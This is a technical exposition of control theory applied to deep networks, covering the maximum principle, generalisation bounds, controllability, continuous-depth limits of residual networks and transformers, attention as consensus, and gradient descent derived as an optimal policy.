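The proof changes the optimal weights to an arbitrary value $\theta$ over a very short stretch of depth and follows the disturbance to the output. For each example, the product of the costate and the disturbance stays constant after that stretch, so its value there gives the first-order effect on the final loss. If the change reduced the loss on average across examples, the original weights could not have been optimal. This version of the principle assumes that $f$ is bounded, that $f$ and $L$ are continuous in the weights, that $f$, $L$ and $\Phi$ have continuous derivatives in the activations, and that all the data lie in a bounded region.

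In the shared-factor example, the average Hamiltonian is $\theta\,\mathbb{E}[p_t x_t]$. With $q = 0.5$ and $m = 1.5$, the product $p_t x_t$ is 1.5 for the first input and −1.5 for the second at every depth, so a slightly larger factor would help the first input exactly as much as it hurt the second. The products average to zero, so the average Hamiltonian is the same for every $\theta$. The maximum principle therefore holds on average, but not for either input alone.

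The condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality. Suppose a control $u$ moves a single input from $x_0 = 0$ according to $\dot{x} = u$ over a depth of 1, and the final loss is $(x_T^2 - 1)^2$. With $u = 0$, the output stays at 0, where the slope of the loss is zero. The costate is then zero and every $u$ gives the same Hamiltonian, so $u = 0$ satisfies the condition with a loss of 1, even though $u = 1$ would reduce the loss to 0.

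If an optimum exists and the maximum principle has only one solution, that solution is the optimum. E and colleagues prove uniqueness for small $T$, assuming smooth functions with bounded derivatives and a Hamiltonian that is strongly concave in the weights, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A quadratic running cost can provide this concavity when $f$ is linear in the weights. They interpret a small $T$ as low capacity, since the activations cannot move far from where they start, so the unique optimum may have a high loss.

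A heavy penalty on the weights involves a similar trade-off. Cipriani and colleagues report from their earlier work that a sufficiently large penalty $\lambda\int|\theta|^2 dt$ guarantees a generalisation bound and a unique solution that depends continuously on the initial data, but they warn that it may make the network perform poorly. In the shared-factor example with $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the best factor moves only from 1 to about 1.10 as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. The solution is very stable, but its output for input 1 misses the target by 0.9 even when that is the only input. For small penalties, Cipriani and colleagues recover many of the earlier results, but only in regions where the cost is locally convex.

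### Could the policy help with transfer?

The policy in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation maps a depth and a distribution to weights. E and colleagues suggest that solving the equation near the path that starts from the training distribution should give a policy that also applies to nearby distributions. This might provide a principled method for transfer learning, which adapts a model to a related task, or for one-shot learning, which works from a single example.

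One of their results gives some support to this idea. They measure the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least root-mean-square distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. For any fixed weights, the expected cost changes by at most $K$ times this distance, with the same constant $K$ for all weights. If the new distribution is a distance $\delta$ away, the expected cost of the old optimal weights rises by at most $K\delta$, and the lowest achievable cost falls by at most $K\delta$. The old weights' cost is therefore within $2K\delta$ of the new minimum.

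But this supports keeping the old weights as much as it supports using a policy. If $q$ moves from 0.5 to 0.6 in the shared-factor example, the old factor of 1.5 gives an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the new optimum. A feedback policy would be worth using only for distributions far enough away that the old weights do badly, yet close enough that the local solution still holds. The policy can also be discontinuous despite the bound on the cost, because when two schedules are nearly tied, a small change in the data can switch the optimal weights from one to the other.

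The policy also needs information that may be missing. The distribution that it takes as input includes the targets, as the term $\mathbb{E}[xy]$ shows in the example. Someone who has only unlabelled inputs from a new task cannot evaluate it. Someone with one labelled example, say the input 1 with target 2, could treat that example as the whole distribution and would get a factor of 2, which fits this pair perfectly and ignores everything else. A policy of this kind could save the computation of retraining once the new distribution is known, but it could not replace data about that distribution. E and colleagues offer the suggestion as an expectation and support it with neither a theorem about transfer nor an experiment. (How a network with fixed weights behaves under a changed distribution is a separate matter.)

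### From the population to a sample

In practice, training has only a sample to work with. E and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the sampled problem has a solution close to the population solution. Let

$$F(\theta)_t = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0} \nabla_\theta H(x_t, p_t, \theta_t),$$

which is minus the gradient of the population cost with respect to the weights at depth $t$, and let $F_N$ be the same quantity averaged over the sample. If the optimal weights $\theta^*$ lie inside their bounds, then $F(\theta^*) = 0$. The theorem looks for weights $\theta^N$ near $\theta^*$ at which $F_N$ is zero.

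The main condition is that $\theta^*$ is stable. This means that there is a constant $K_\rho$ such that any two weight schedules $\phi$ and $\psi$ within some distance $\rho$ of $\theta^*$ satisfy

$$\|\phi - \psi\| \le K_\rho\, \|F(\phi) - F(\psi)\|.$$

Two schedules that differ noticeably must therefore have noticeably different gradients. This rules out a flat valley floor, where the weights could change while the gradient stayed at zero.

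The shared-factor example has such a valley if there is no running cost. Only the integral of $\theta$ affects the output, so a schedule that does all its multiplying in the first half of the network is as good as one that spreads it evenly. Adding $\lambda\int\theta^2 dt$ makes the even schedule the unique optimum and restores stability. Flat directions also occur in practical networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. E and colleagues note that when the solutions form a valley, the sampled solution may still lie close to the valley, though not to any particular point in it.

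For a stable solution, the theorem gives positive constants such that

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\|\theta^N - \theta^*\| \ge Cs\big] \le 4\exp\left(-\frac{N s^2}{K_1 + K_2 s}\right) \quad \text{for } 0 < s \le s_0.$$

Bounds of the same form hold for the probability that $\theta^N$ fails to solve the sampled equation $F_N = 0$ and for the probability that the costs of $\theta^N$ and $\theta^*$ differ by more than $s$. The likely error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The example without a running cost shows this rate. Its sampled optimum is $m_N = 1 + q_N$, where $q_N$ is the fraction of the sample with input 1. For $q = 0.5$, the factor $m_N$ typically differs from 1.5 by about 0.05 with 100 examples and by about 0.005 with 10,000.

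The number of weights does not appear in the bound, whereas classical generalisation bounds get worse as a model gains parameters. Here the weights can vary freely with depth and are in effect infinite in number. Assumptions of stability and smoothness replace the classical limit on the number of parameters.

Still, a developer could not use the theorem to certify a trained network, because the theorem's constants depend on the depth, the dimensions and the stability of an unknown population solution. Suppose $s = 0.1$ and $K_2$ is negligible. If $K_1$ is 100, the bound falls below 1 at about 14,000 examples, but if $K_1$ is a million, it takes about 140 million. With fewer examples, the bound is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

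The larger difficulty is that the theorem shows only that a stable population solution has a sampled solution nearby, not that the weights produced by a training run lie near a population solution. A sampled problem can also have solutions that memorise the sample and correspond to nothing in the population, and the theorem does not rule out gradient descent ending at one of these. Moreover, the bound on the cost compares two different sets of weights, $\theta^N$ and $\theta^*$, whereas a developer usually wants to know how one trained network's loss on its sample relates to its loss on new data.

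### When one control can steer every input

Even without statistical error, there may be no single set of weights that serves all the inputs well. A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any desired state, some control takes it from the first to the second. For a network, we can combine $s$ inputs into one large state whose $s$ parts all follow the same differential equation, and ask whether a single open-loop control can bring each part to its own target.

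The shared-factor network fails this test because activations that start at 1 and −1 can only become $m$ and $-m$. Adding a shift made two inputs controllable in the example, but a factor and a shift cannot place three inputs independently, because every map they produce is a straight line. A nonlinear activation function removes this limit.

A one-dimensional example has dynamics $\dot{x} = w\tanh(Wx + b)$, with $w$, $W$ and $b$ as controls. Setting $W = 0$ shifts all inputs equally, and setting $W = 1$ and $b = 0$ moves each input at a speed proportional to $\tanh(x)$. Changing the sign of $w$ reverses either motion. If we shift right at unit speed for a short time $\varepsilon$, apply the tanh motion with $w = 1$ for the same time, shift back, and reverse the tanh motion, the four steps leave a net displacement of about $\varepsilon^2(1 - \tanh^2 x)$. Similarly, a driver can move a car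 sideways into a parking space by combining steering with driving forwards and backwards.

| Motion | Effect on input −1 | Effect on input 0 | Effect on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh motion | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Four-step manoeuvre (in units of $\varepsilon^2$) | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |

No row is a combination of the other two, so together the motions can push the three inputs in any combination of directions, even though every input receives the same control at every moment. Longer manoeuvres produce higher powers of $\tanh x$, because the derivative of tanh is quadratic in tanh, so each further manoeuvre raises the power by one. With enough of these powers, the control can move any number of distinct inputs independently.

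A theorem by Paulo Tabuada and Bahman Gharesifard, restated in a review they wrote with Rodríguez Abella and others, uses the same property. It requires the activation function, or one of its derivatives, to satisfy a differential equation with a quadratic right-hand side. The logistic function and tanh satisfy such an equation, as does the derivative of softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. The theorem solves two problems for continuous-depth residual networks. The first is memorisation, in which the network must map a finite set of inputs as close as we like to their targets. Under further technical assumptions, the fit can be exact for almost all data sets.

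The second is universal approximation. The network must now approximate a continuous function everywhere on a bounded region, including between the samples. If the inputs have $n_1$ dimensions and the outputs have $o$, a width of $2\max\{n_1, o\} + 1$ neurons per layer is enough to reach any desired accuracy. For images of 784 pixels and ten output classes, that is 1,569 neurons per layer.

The extra width lets trajectories move around each other. Two trajectories of the same differential equation can never meet, so on a line they keep their order, and no control can send both 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. In a plane, a half-turn about the midpoint swaps the two inputs without a collision. The network therefore first embeds its input in a space with enough dimensions for such movements, then reads off the output.

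The width stays fixed as the required accuracy rises, but a real network must approximate the continuous schedule of weights with separate layers. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues note that, for known weights and under suitable smoothness and boundedness conditions, enough layers make the error as small as we like, and that greater accuracy generally requires more layers.

Universal approximation implies that some weights have nearly zero population risk if the target is a continuous function of the input, the inputs lie in a bounded region and there is no running cost. The target is not a function of the input if the same input can come with different targets. For example, if the input 1 came with target 2 half the time and target 0 the other half, the best output would be 1, which has a squared error of 1.

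Other results concern a weaker task, in which the outputs must match a desired distribution but any individual input may land anywhere. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues cite proofs that the weights of a continuous-depth network can be chosen to carry a given initial distribution arbitrarily close to a given final one. This is useful for estimating probability densities, but a classifier has to send each photograph to the correct label.

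### Existing weights and weights that training finds

Controllability guarantees that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. If $w$, $W$ and $b$ all start at zero in the network $\dot{x} = w\tanh(Wx + b)$, the derivative of the cost with respect to $w$ contains the factor $\tanh(0) = 0$, and the derivatives with respect to $W$ and $b$ contain the factor $w = 0$. Every gradient is then zero for every data set, so gradient descent never changes the weights, even if weights with a tiny loss exist. Random initial weights avoid this problem, but controllability still does not guarantee that gradient descent will converge to suitable weights.

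E and colleagues point out that even when the Hamiltonian is strongly concave at each depth, the overall objective can be highly non-convex in the weights, because the activations pass repeatedly through a nonlinear function. The results of Cipriani and colleagues for light regularisation therefore concern local minimisers. To stabilise training in that setting, they add a term to the objective that discourages large changes in the weights between iterations. This addresses the instability of methods based on the maximum principle but does not guarantee that they reach the global optimum.

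The existence of suitable weights also does not determine which function a network learns from a finite sample. The memorisation result requires no relation between inputs and targets, so it applies to random labels as well as correct ones. Even with correct labels, many continuous functions pass through the same sample points and differ in between, and universal approximation guarantees weights that approximate each of them. Some of these weights have a low population risk, while others fit only the sample. Which weights training produces depends on the running cost, the initial weights and the path of gradient descent.

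## Do real trained networks behave as the control theory of depth assumes?

The continuous theory of depth describes a real network well only if each layer changes the activations by a small amount and neighbouring layers have similar weights. Training adjusts each layer's weights individually, so it doesn't guarantee either condition. Backpropagation works without them, but results proved for continuous depth, such as the mean-field equations, apply to trained networks only if something like these conditions holds.

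### Small steps are not enough

Let $D$ be the number of layers, and write the residual layer with an explicit step size:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{1}{D} f(x_t, \theta_t).$$

If the weights $\theta_t$ are the values of a smooth function at the points $t/D$, the network is Euler's method for the differential equation, and the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/D$. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) shows that the gap can persist if the weights are bounded but not smooth. In one example, the correction is $f = \theta^2$ and the weights alternate between 1 and −1, so each layer adds $1/D$ and the whole network adds 1 at any depth. A continuous schedule that joins these weights by straight lines passes through zero between consecutive layers, so the differential equation adds only $1/3$.

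They also trained two networks with 300 layers on simple functions. For $x^2/2$ the activations followed smooth paths that did not cross. For $-x^2/2$ the paths were jagged and crossed each other, which the solutions of a differential equation cannot do.

The usual test for a limit is to train the same design at many depths $D$, since a single network cannot show whether one exists. If the size of the weights is proportional to $D^{-\beta}$, a plot of its logarithm against $\log D$ is a straight line with slope $-\beta$. Multiplying the weights by $D^{\beta}$ removes this shrinkage. The rescaled weights are approaching a continuous function of depth if the largest difference between neighbouring layers falls towards zero as $D$ grows, and otherwise they have no such limit.

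### Three kinds of deep network

Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, using layers of the form $x_{t+1} = x_t + \delta_t\,\sigma(A_t x_t + b_t)$, where training sets both the scale $\delta_t$ and the weights. Their fully connected networks used either tanh, with one scale shared by all layers, or ReLU, with a separate scale for each layer. They trained networks of 3 to 10,321 layers on 1,024 ten-dimensional synthetic examples, and networks of 3 to 942 layers on MNIST digits compressed to 25 dimensions. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images.

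| Network | Size of weights as depth $D$ grows | Rescaled differences between neighbours | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | Scale $\propto D^{-0.7}$, weights $\propto D^{-0.2}$ or $D^{-0.3}$ | Shrink roughly as $D^{-1/2}$ | A linear differential equation |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Smooth part of scale times weights $\propto D^{-0.8}$ or $D^{-0.9}$ | Grow | Probably a stochastic differential equation |
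| Convolutional, 8 to 121 layers | Almost constant | Do not vanish | No continuous limit; a few layers keep large weights |

None of these matches the standard assumption, in which the scale is proportional to $1/D$ and the weights approach a smooth, non-zero function without any rescaling. The tanh networks came closest, because their weights were smooth after rescaling. But as the weights shrink, so does the input to tanh, and for small inputs $\tanh(z)$ is almost equal to $z$. With weights proportional to $D^{-0.3}$, an input of 1 falls to about 0.06 at 10,000 layers, where tanh differs from a straight line by about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this scaling the activations approach the solution of

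$$\dot{x} = \bar{A}(s)\,x + \bar{b}(s),$$

where $s$ is depth measured from 0 to 1 and $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the rescaled weights. The nonlinear function has disappeared. The limiting network can therefore only produce outputs that are linear functions of the input plus a constant, so it is no longer a universal approximator.

In the ReLU networks, the weights had a smooth trend across layers and an irregular part that resembled the steps of a random walk. The tanh networks had almost no irregular part. When Cohen and colleagues deleted the irregular part from the ReLU networks, the loss on the synthetic data rose about tenfold, so the trained networks depended on it. However, the theorem for the stochastic limit requires a smooth activation function, so that limit is a conjecture for ReLU.

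The convolutional result is the most relevant to practice because the networks resembled the image classifiers then in use. But it covers the smallest range of depths, and Cohen and colleagues left out batch normalisation to simplify the analysis.

### Why initial weights matter

Networks usually start from random weights that are independent across layers. The layers' contributions therefore partly cancel, so $D$ contributions of size $1/D$ add up to only about $1/\sqrt{D}$. With 10,000 layers, the total would be about 0.01, which would hardly change the input. Contributions of size $1/\sqrt{D}$ add up to about 1. *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) derives the scaling that makes a network's output respond best to differences between inputs. It finds that the best scale depends strongly on depth and only weakly on other settings, which explains why $1/\sqrt{D}$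 works across many designs.

Training tends to preserve this choice. *Convergence and Implicit Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (2022) reports experiments with a trainable scale in networks of 8 to 1,024 layers. Networks whose scale started at $1/\sqrt{D}$ stayed close to it throughout training, while the final scaling of other networks depended on their initial scaling. The exponents that Cohen and colleagues measured are therefore unlikely to be the same for all trained networks.

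If initial conditions persist, a network that starts smooth might also stay smooth. The gradient for a layer depends on its activations, its weights and the costate that reaches it. When each layer makes a change of order $1/D$, activations and costates barely differ between neighbours. If the weights are similar too, neighbouring layers receive similar gradients and therefore similar updates. Sander and colleagues prove this for networks whose corrections are linear, provided the initial loss is small and neighbouring weights start within a constant times $1/D$ of each other. The differences then remain of order $1/D$ throughout training, and as $D$ grows the weights approach a continuous limit at rate $1/D$.

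Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, extend the result to nonlinear networks. (A neural ODE is a model in which a neural network defines the right-hand side of a differential equation.) Each layer of their networks has an inner weight matrix, which is random but identical in every layer, and an outer matrix that starts at zero. The step size is fixed at $1/D$. For any finite training time $\tau$, the differences between the weights of neighbouring layers stay below $K/D$, so the network still approaches a neural ODE as depth increases.

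The constant in this bound can be very large, since $K = \beta \tau e^{\alpha \tau}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the data and the network. If $\alpha = 1$, extending training from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 10$ multiplies $K$ by about 81,000. For unlimited training time, Marion and colleagues prove convergence when the layers are wide enough, with a width at least proportional to the number of training examples. With this width, the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large, and training fits the data exactly. The theorems also assume a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU, and they describe gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

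These proofs are compatible with the measurements by Cohen and colleagues. Marion and colleagues fix the step size at $1/D$ and start all layers with the same weights, whereas Cohen and colleagues let training change the step size. Gradient descent can preserve smoothness, but the proofs give no reason to expect it to create smoothness from independent random weights.

### Recomputing the activations

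A practical use of the continuous view gives another test. Backpropagation needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing them takes far more memory than storing the weights. For a 152-layer residual network with 128 images per batch, Sander and colleagues put the memory needed to compute gradients at about 22 GiB, compared with 220 MiB for the parameters. The solution of a differential equation can instead be run backwards from the output, so nothing needs storing. For a residual network, the corresponding approximation is

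$$x_t \approx x_{t+1} - \frac{1}{D} f(x_{t+1}, \theta_t).$$

In the two-weight network used earlier to derive backpropagation, the last layer mapped 1.1 to 1.32 with a weight of 0.2. Running that layer backwards gives $1.32 - 0.2 \times 1.32 = 1.056$ instead of 1.1, an error of 4%. More layers with smaller steps would reduce the error.

The method failed when Sander and colleagues applied it to a standard 101-layer network on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. They used it only in the third stage, whose 23 blocks were too few for accurate gradients. It worked on much deeper networks that they had first trained with the same weights in every block of a stage. After they copied these weights into a network with 100 blocks per stage and let each block's weights change separately, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.1%. The standard 101-layer network reached 77.8%.

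Successful recovery of activations is little evidence that weights vary smoothly across layers. The recovery error depends on the size of each layer's correction, not on how much neighbouring weights differ, so a network with small but irregular steps would pass this test. Heun's method, a more accurate scheme that averages the slopes at the two ends of a step, does benefit from smooth weights. In experiments on CIFAR-10, it gave better gradients than the Euler version at the same depth.

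### Penalising changes between layers

A developer can also use the cost function to make the weights vary smoothly with depth. A network with enough layers can reproduce a weight schedule that is known in advance, but when training chooses the weights separately for each network depth, the best weights for 10, 100 and 1,000 layers need not approach a common schedule. Older theorems in numerical optimal control, which Rodríguez Abella and colleagues review, avoid this problem by assuming that the optimal continuous control changes at a limited rate.

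A result by Matthew Thorpe and Yves van Gennip, which the review describes, replaces that assumption with a penalty on weights that change too fast across layers. A penalty of this kind is

$$\lambda D \sum_{t} \|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\|^2,$$

which approximates $\lambda \int \|\dot\theta\|^2 ds$ in the continuous problem. For weights that follow a smooth curve, each difference is of order $1/D$, each square is of order $1/D^2$, and the penalty stays finite as layers are added. For the alternating weights 1 and −1, each squared difference is 4, so the penalty grows like $4\lambda D^2$. Jagged schedules become too expensive, and the best discrete weights must approach a continuous schedule that is optimal for the continuous problem.

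Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights, would not have this effect, because its penalty is the same for the alternating schedule as for one in which every weight is 1. The theorem also compares the best solutions of the two penalised problems, and gradient descent may not find either.

### A running cost for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have residual connections. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, turn an existing transformer into a continuous-time model, but they do not match one layer to one time step. They treat the whole stack of layers as a single function $f$ that gives the velocity of the activations $X$, and apply it $M$ times with the same weights:

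$$X_{m+1} = X_m + \Delta t\, f(X_m, t_m; \theta).$$

This avoids the question of whether neighbouring layers have similar weights, because the repeated steps share all their weights by construction. The layers inside the stack may differ by any amount.

The training objective is the usual loss plus a running cost on the squared velocity, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\Delta t \sum_m \|f(X_m, t_m; \theta)\|^2$. This term comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution to another at the lowest cost, and it favours short, direct paths. Suppose a single activation must go from 0 to 1 in two steps of length 0.5, with $\lambda = 1$. The running cost is 0.5 if the activation moves to 0.5 and then to 1, but 5 if it moves to 2 and then back to 1, although the output is the same.

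Without the running cost, infinitely many velocity fields produce the same outputs, some of them with long and winding paths. Kan and colleagues prove that the continuous problem has a unique solution exactly when $\lambda$ is positive. If $\lambda$ is also larger than $TB^2$, where $T$ is the total time and $B$ measures how much the output layer can amplify its input, then a difference between two inputs grows by at most a factor of

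$$\frac{B}{1 - TB^2/\lambda},$$

with a further term for any difference between their targets. For $T = B = 1$, this factor is 11 when $\lambda = 1.1$ and 2 when $\lambda = 2$. The proof uses the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and assumes a convex final loss. It applies to the best velocity field among all admissible functions, whereas training adjusts the weights of one transformer and may stop far from that optimum.

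Kan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. The first four rows below show test accuracy (higher is better), and the last three show test loss (lower is better).

| Task and baseline | Parameters, baseline and new model | Baseline | New model without running cost | New model with running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, Set Transformer | 0.86M, 0.65M | 87.4% | – | 89.9% |
| MNIST digits, Vision Transformer | 93K, 18K | 93.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
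| Cats and dogs, Vision Transformer | 1.77M, 1.48M | 77.6% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Film reviews, encoder-only transformer | 4.74M, 2.37M | 83.9% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Shakespeare by character, nanoGPT | 10.65M, 6.16M | 2.68 | – | 1.44 |
| Shakespeare by word, GPT-2 | 123.7M, 123.7M | 5.18 | – | 4.96 |
| OpenWebText, GPT-2 | 123.7M, 123.7M | 3.21 | – | 3.03 |

The most striking result is the character model's 46% lower test loss with 42% fewer parameters. That loss was measured at the end of training on a small body of text, and Kan and colleagues attribute lower test losses partly to less overfitting, so stopping the baseline earlier might have closed some of the gap. The OpenWebText run, on about 9 billion tokens, is a better guide to language modelling at scale. Its loss was 5.6% lower, with no reduction in parameters, but this is the only result without a measure of variation between runs. The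 model had 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the gain would hold in a much larger one.

The method both reuses the stack and adds a running cost, and the middle column separates the effects of these two changes. On MNIST, reusing the stack produced almost all the improvement, and the running cost added 0.3 percentage points. On film reviews, reusing the stack lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the running cost then raised it by 1.9. The main results for text generation include no version without the running cost, so they do not show how much of the gain came from it.

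Reusing the stack also takes more computation, because each step runs all of its layers and $M$ steps therefore take about $M$ times as much work as one pass. Two models with the same number of parameters therefore use different amounts of computation unless $M$ is 1. Kan and colleagues describe the overhead of the running cost as negligible, but that refers only to computing the penalty, not to the extra passes.

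Anyone could obtain these gains without control theory, by looping a transformer and penalising the squared size of its updates. The experiments still train with backpropagation and don't solve a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. The choice of what to penalise came from control theory, as did the argument that the penalty should stabilise the outputs. Control theory may also have helped with the design. Kan and colleagues found that the same penalty sometimes worsened an earlier continuous-time transformer, which gave each layer its own differential equation. They attribute this to the abrupt change of dynamics between layers, which breaks the smoothness their theory requires. Showing that this particular penalty matters would require comparing it with equally well-tuned weight decay, dropout or early stopping, at equal computation.

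### Attention as a consensus process

A network normally processes each example independently, but the tokens of a single text interact inside a transformer. The attention mechanism updates each token's activations using a weighted average over the tokens it can attend to, with positive weights. Control theorists study similar averaging in consensus problems, for example when robots must agree on a direction using only what each observes of the others.

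Rodríguez Abella and colleagues write a simplified attention layer in continuous depth as

$$\dot{z}_i = P_i\, U \sum_j a_{ij}\, z_j.$$

Here $z_i$ holds the activations of token $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The matrix $U$ transforms the average, and $P_i$ removes any part of the movement that would change the length of $z_i$. The attention weights depend on the tokens, which makes the system nonlinear.

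With two tokens on a circle, equal attention weights and $U$ equal to the identity, each token turns towards the other. The angle $d$ between them obeys $\dot{d} = -\sin d$. If they start 90 degrees apart, the angle is about 40 degrees after one unit of depth and 6 degrees after three. Only tokens that start exactly opposite each other do not converge, and even a slight disturbance would set them moving.

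The general theorems also assume no feedforward layers, which process each token of a transformer's input separately. The earliest proofs covered a single attention head and weight matrices proportional to the identity. Real layers run several attention heads in parallel. In the setting of these proofs, all tokens converged to one position from almost every starting point, though they could first form several clusters that lasted for some time.

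Later results, some by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues themselves, allow more general weights for causal attention, in which a token sees only itself and those before it. The first token then develops independently of the rest and the others follow it:

- If $U$ is the identity in every head, the first token stays where it is and almost all starting positions of the others lead to it.
- With one head and a constant symmetric $U$, the first token moves to the direction that $U$ stretches most, up to sign.
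- With one head and a symmetric $U$ that varies with depth, the tokens gather in a cluster that follows this direction as it moves. The cluster is wider if the direction changes quickly.

No fully general proof covers real transformers, which have several heads, feedforward layers and matrices that are generally not symmetric. The review therefore reports experiments on two trained language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B. Because the theory concerns unlimited depth, the experimenters repeatedly fed the final activations back into the first layer. They measured 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the first token and all the tokens, which is zero when all the tokens point the same way. Averaged over 100 prompts of 200 random tokens each, this measure went to zero in both models, with and without feedforward layers. Feedforward layers sped up convergence in GPT-2 XL and slowed it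 in GPT-Neo.

The tokens also converged when random weights replaced the trained ones, even with new random weights on every pass. This suggests that the architecture can produce this tendency without training.

How far it affects a model in normal use is less clear. In one demonstration, GPT-2 XL processed an ordinary English sentence. After one pass through the layers, the model's usual depth, the activations still decoded to a variety of words, but after four passes they all decoded to "The". Complete collapse therefore appeared well beyond the depth for which the model was trained, when its first layer was receiving inputs unlike any in training. The experiments are evidence of a pull towards agreement that grows with depth, but they do not show that tokens become indistinguishable in a model of normal depth.

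Rodríguez Abella and colleagues cite PIDformer, a transformer with feedback controllers in its blocks that are meant to prevent consensus and make the model less sensitive to disturbed inputs. Training a model to pass its activations through the same stack repeatedly may also help, since the models Kan and colleagues trained this way still predict text better than their baselines.

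## Can gradient descent itself be derived as an optimal policy?

Gradient descent is the optimal policy when the objective covers only one small step and penalizes the length of that step. Over a longer horizon, the optimal policy should still move downhill, but on the value function instead of the loss, and the two downhill directions can differ. In this version of the control problem, the weights are the state, their rate of change is the control, and a policy maps the current weights to an update.

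### One step ahead

Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the training loss. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the new loss is roughly $\ell(\theta) + \nabla\ell(\theta)^\top\Delta$. Like a Hamiltonian that is linear in the weights, this approximation has no optimum until we add a penalty on the squared length of the step:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell(\theta) + \nabla\ell(\theta)^\top\Delta + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\eta}.$$

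Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\nabla\ell(\theta) + \Delta/\eta = 0$, so $\Delta = -\eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$. This is gradient descent, and the learning rate $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight on long steps.

The gradient descent step is optimal for the approximated loss, which may differ a good deal from the real one. For example, with $\ell = \theta^2/2$, a current weight of 1 and a learning rate of 3, gradient descent moves the weight to −2 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2. Using the true loss with the same penalty, the optimal step moves the weight to 0.25 and lowers the loss to about 0.03. Vastola and colleagues note that keeping the second-order term of the approximation gives a regularised form of Newton's method, $\Delta = -(I/\eta + H)^{-1}\nabla\ell$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This formula is exact for a quadratic loss.

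The result also depends on how we measure the length of a step, which the loss does not determine. If the gradient is $(4, 1)$, the best step under the penalty above moves the first weight four times as far as the second. If we instead limit the largest change to any single weight, the best step moves both by the same amount.

### Planning the whole run

To look further ahead, Vastola and colleagues add up both costs over all future training time:

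$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(\frac{\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{2\eta} + k\,\ell(\theta_t)\right)e^{-\gamma t}\,dt.$$

The constant $k$ sets the weight of the loss relative to the cost of movement, and the discount rate $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight of future costs decays. With $\gamma = 10$, a cost one time unit in the future has less than 1/20,000 of the weight of the same cost now.

A path that minimises $J$ must satisfy the Euler-Lagrange equation, the condition that small changes to the path leave the cost unchanged to first order. Here it becomes

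$$\ddot\theta_t = \gamma\dot\theta_t + \eta k\nabla\ell(\theta_t).$$

Under heavy discounting, the acceleration on the left is small compared with the other two terms. Dropping it leaves

$$\dot\theta_t = -\frac{\eta k}{\gamma}\nabla\ell(\theta_t),$$

which is gradient descent in continuous time. Under light discounting the acceleration matters, so the velocity becomes a variable with its own equation of motion. Vastola and colleagues identify this velocity with momentum, the device by which practical optimisers continue partly in the direction of earlier steps.

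The resemblance is looser than the shared name suggests. In practical momentum, the loss pulls the weights downhill and friction slows them, so both terms on the right would have a minus sign. Here both have a plus sign. The difference is easiest to see from the value function $V(\theta)$, the lowest discounted cost from weights $\theta$ onward. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and its slope determines the optimal policy:

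$$\gamma V + \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2 = k\,\ell, \qquad \dot\theta = -\eta\nabla V(\theta).$$

The optimal velocity therefore depends only on the current weights, so a learner that knows the loss doesn't need past gradients. The learner performs gradient descent on $V$. When $\gamma$ is large, $V$ is close to $k\ell/\gamma$, so this is approximately gradient descent on the loss.

### Decay rates for a quadratic loss

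With one weight and a loss $\ell = \tfrac12 h(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, the equation has an exact solution:

$$\theta_t = \theta^* + c_+e^{r_+t} + c_-e^{r_-t}, \qquad r_\pm = \frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} + \eta k h}.$$

The two exponents have opposite signs. The starting weight fixes only the sum $c_+ + c_-$, so we need a second condition, which comes from minimizing $J$ over infinite time. The growing term adds a discounted cost proportional to $c_+^2e^{(2r_+-\gamma)t}$, and $2r_+ - \gamma$ is positive for every discount rate. Any nonzero $c_+$ therefore makes the total cost infinite, which leaves only the decaying solution.

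| Discount rate $\gamma$ (with $\eta kh = 1$) | Growing exponent $r_+$ | Decay rate $-r_-$ | Rate predicted by gradient descent, $1/\gamma$ | Time to halve the distance to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10.099 | 0.099 | 0.1 | 7.0 |

At a discount rate of 10, gradient descent is accurate to about 1%. At a discount rate of 1 it is already well off.

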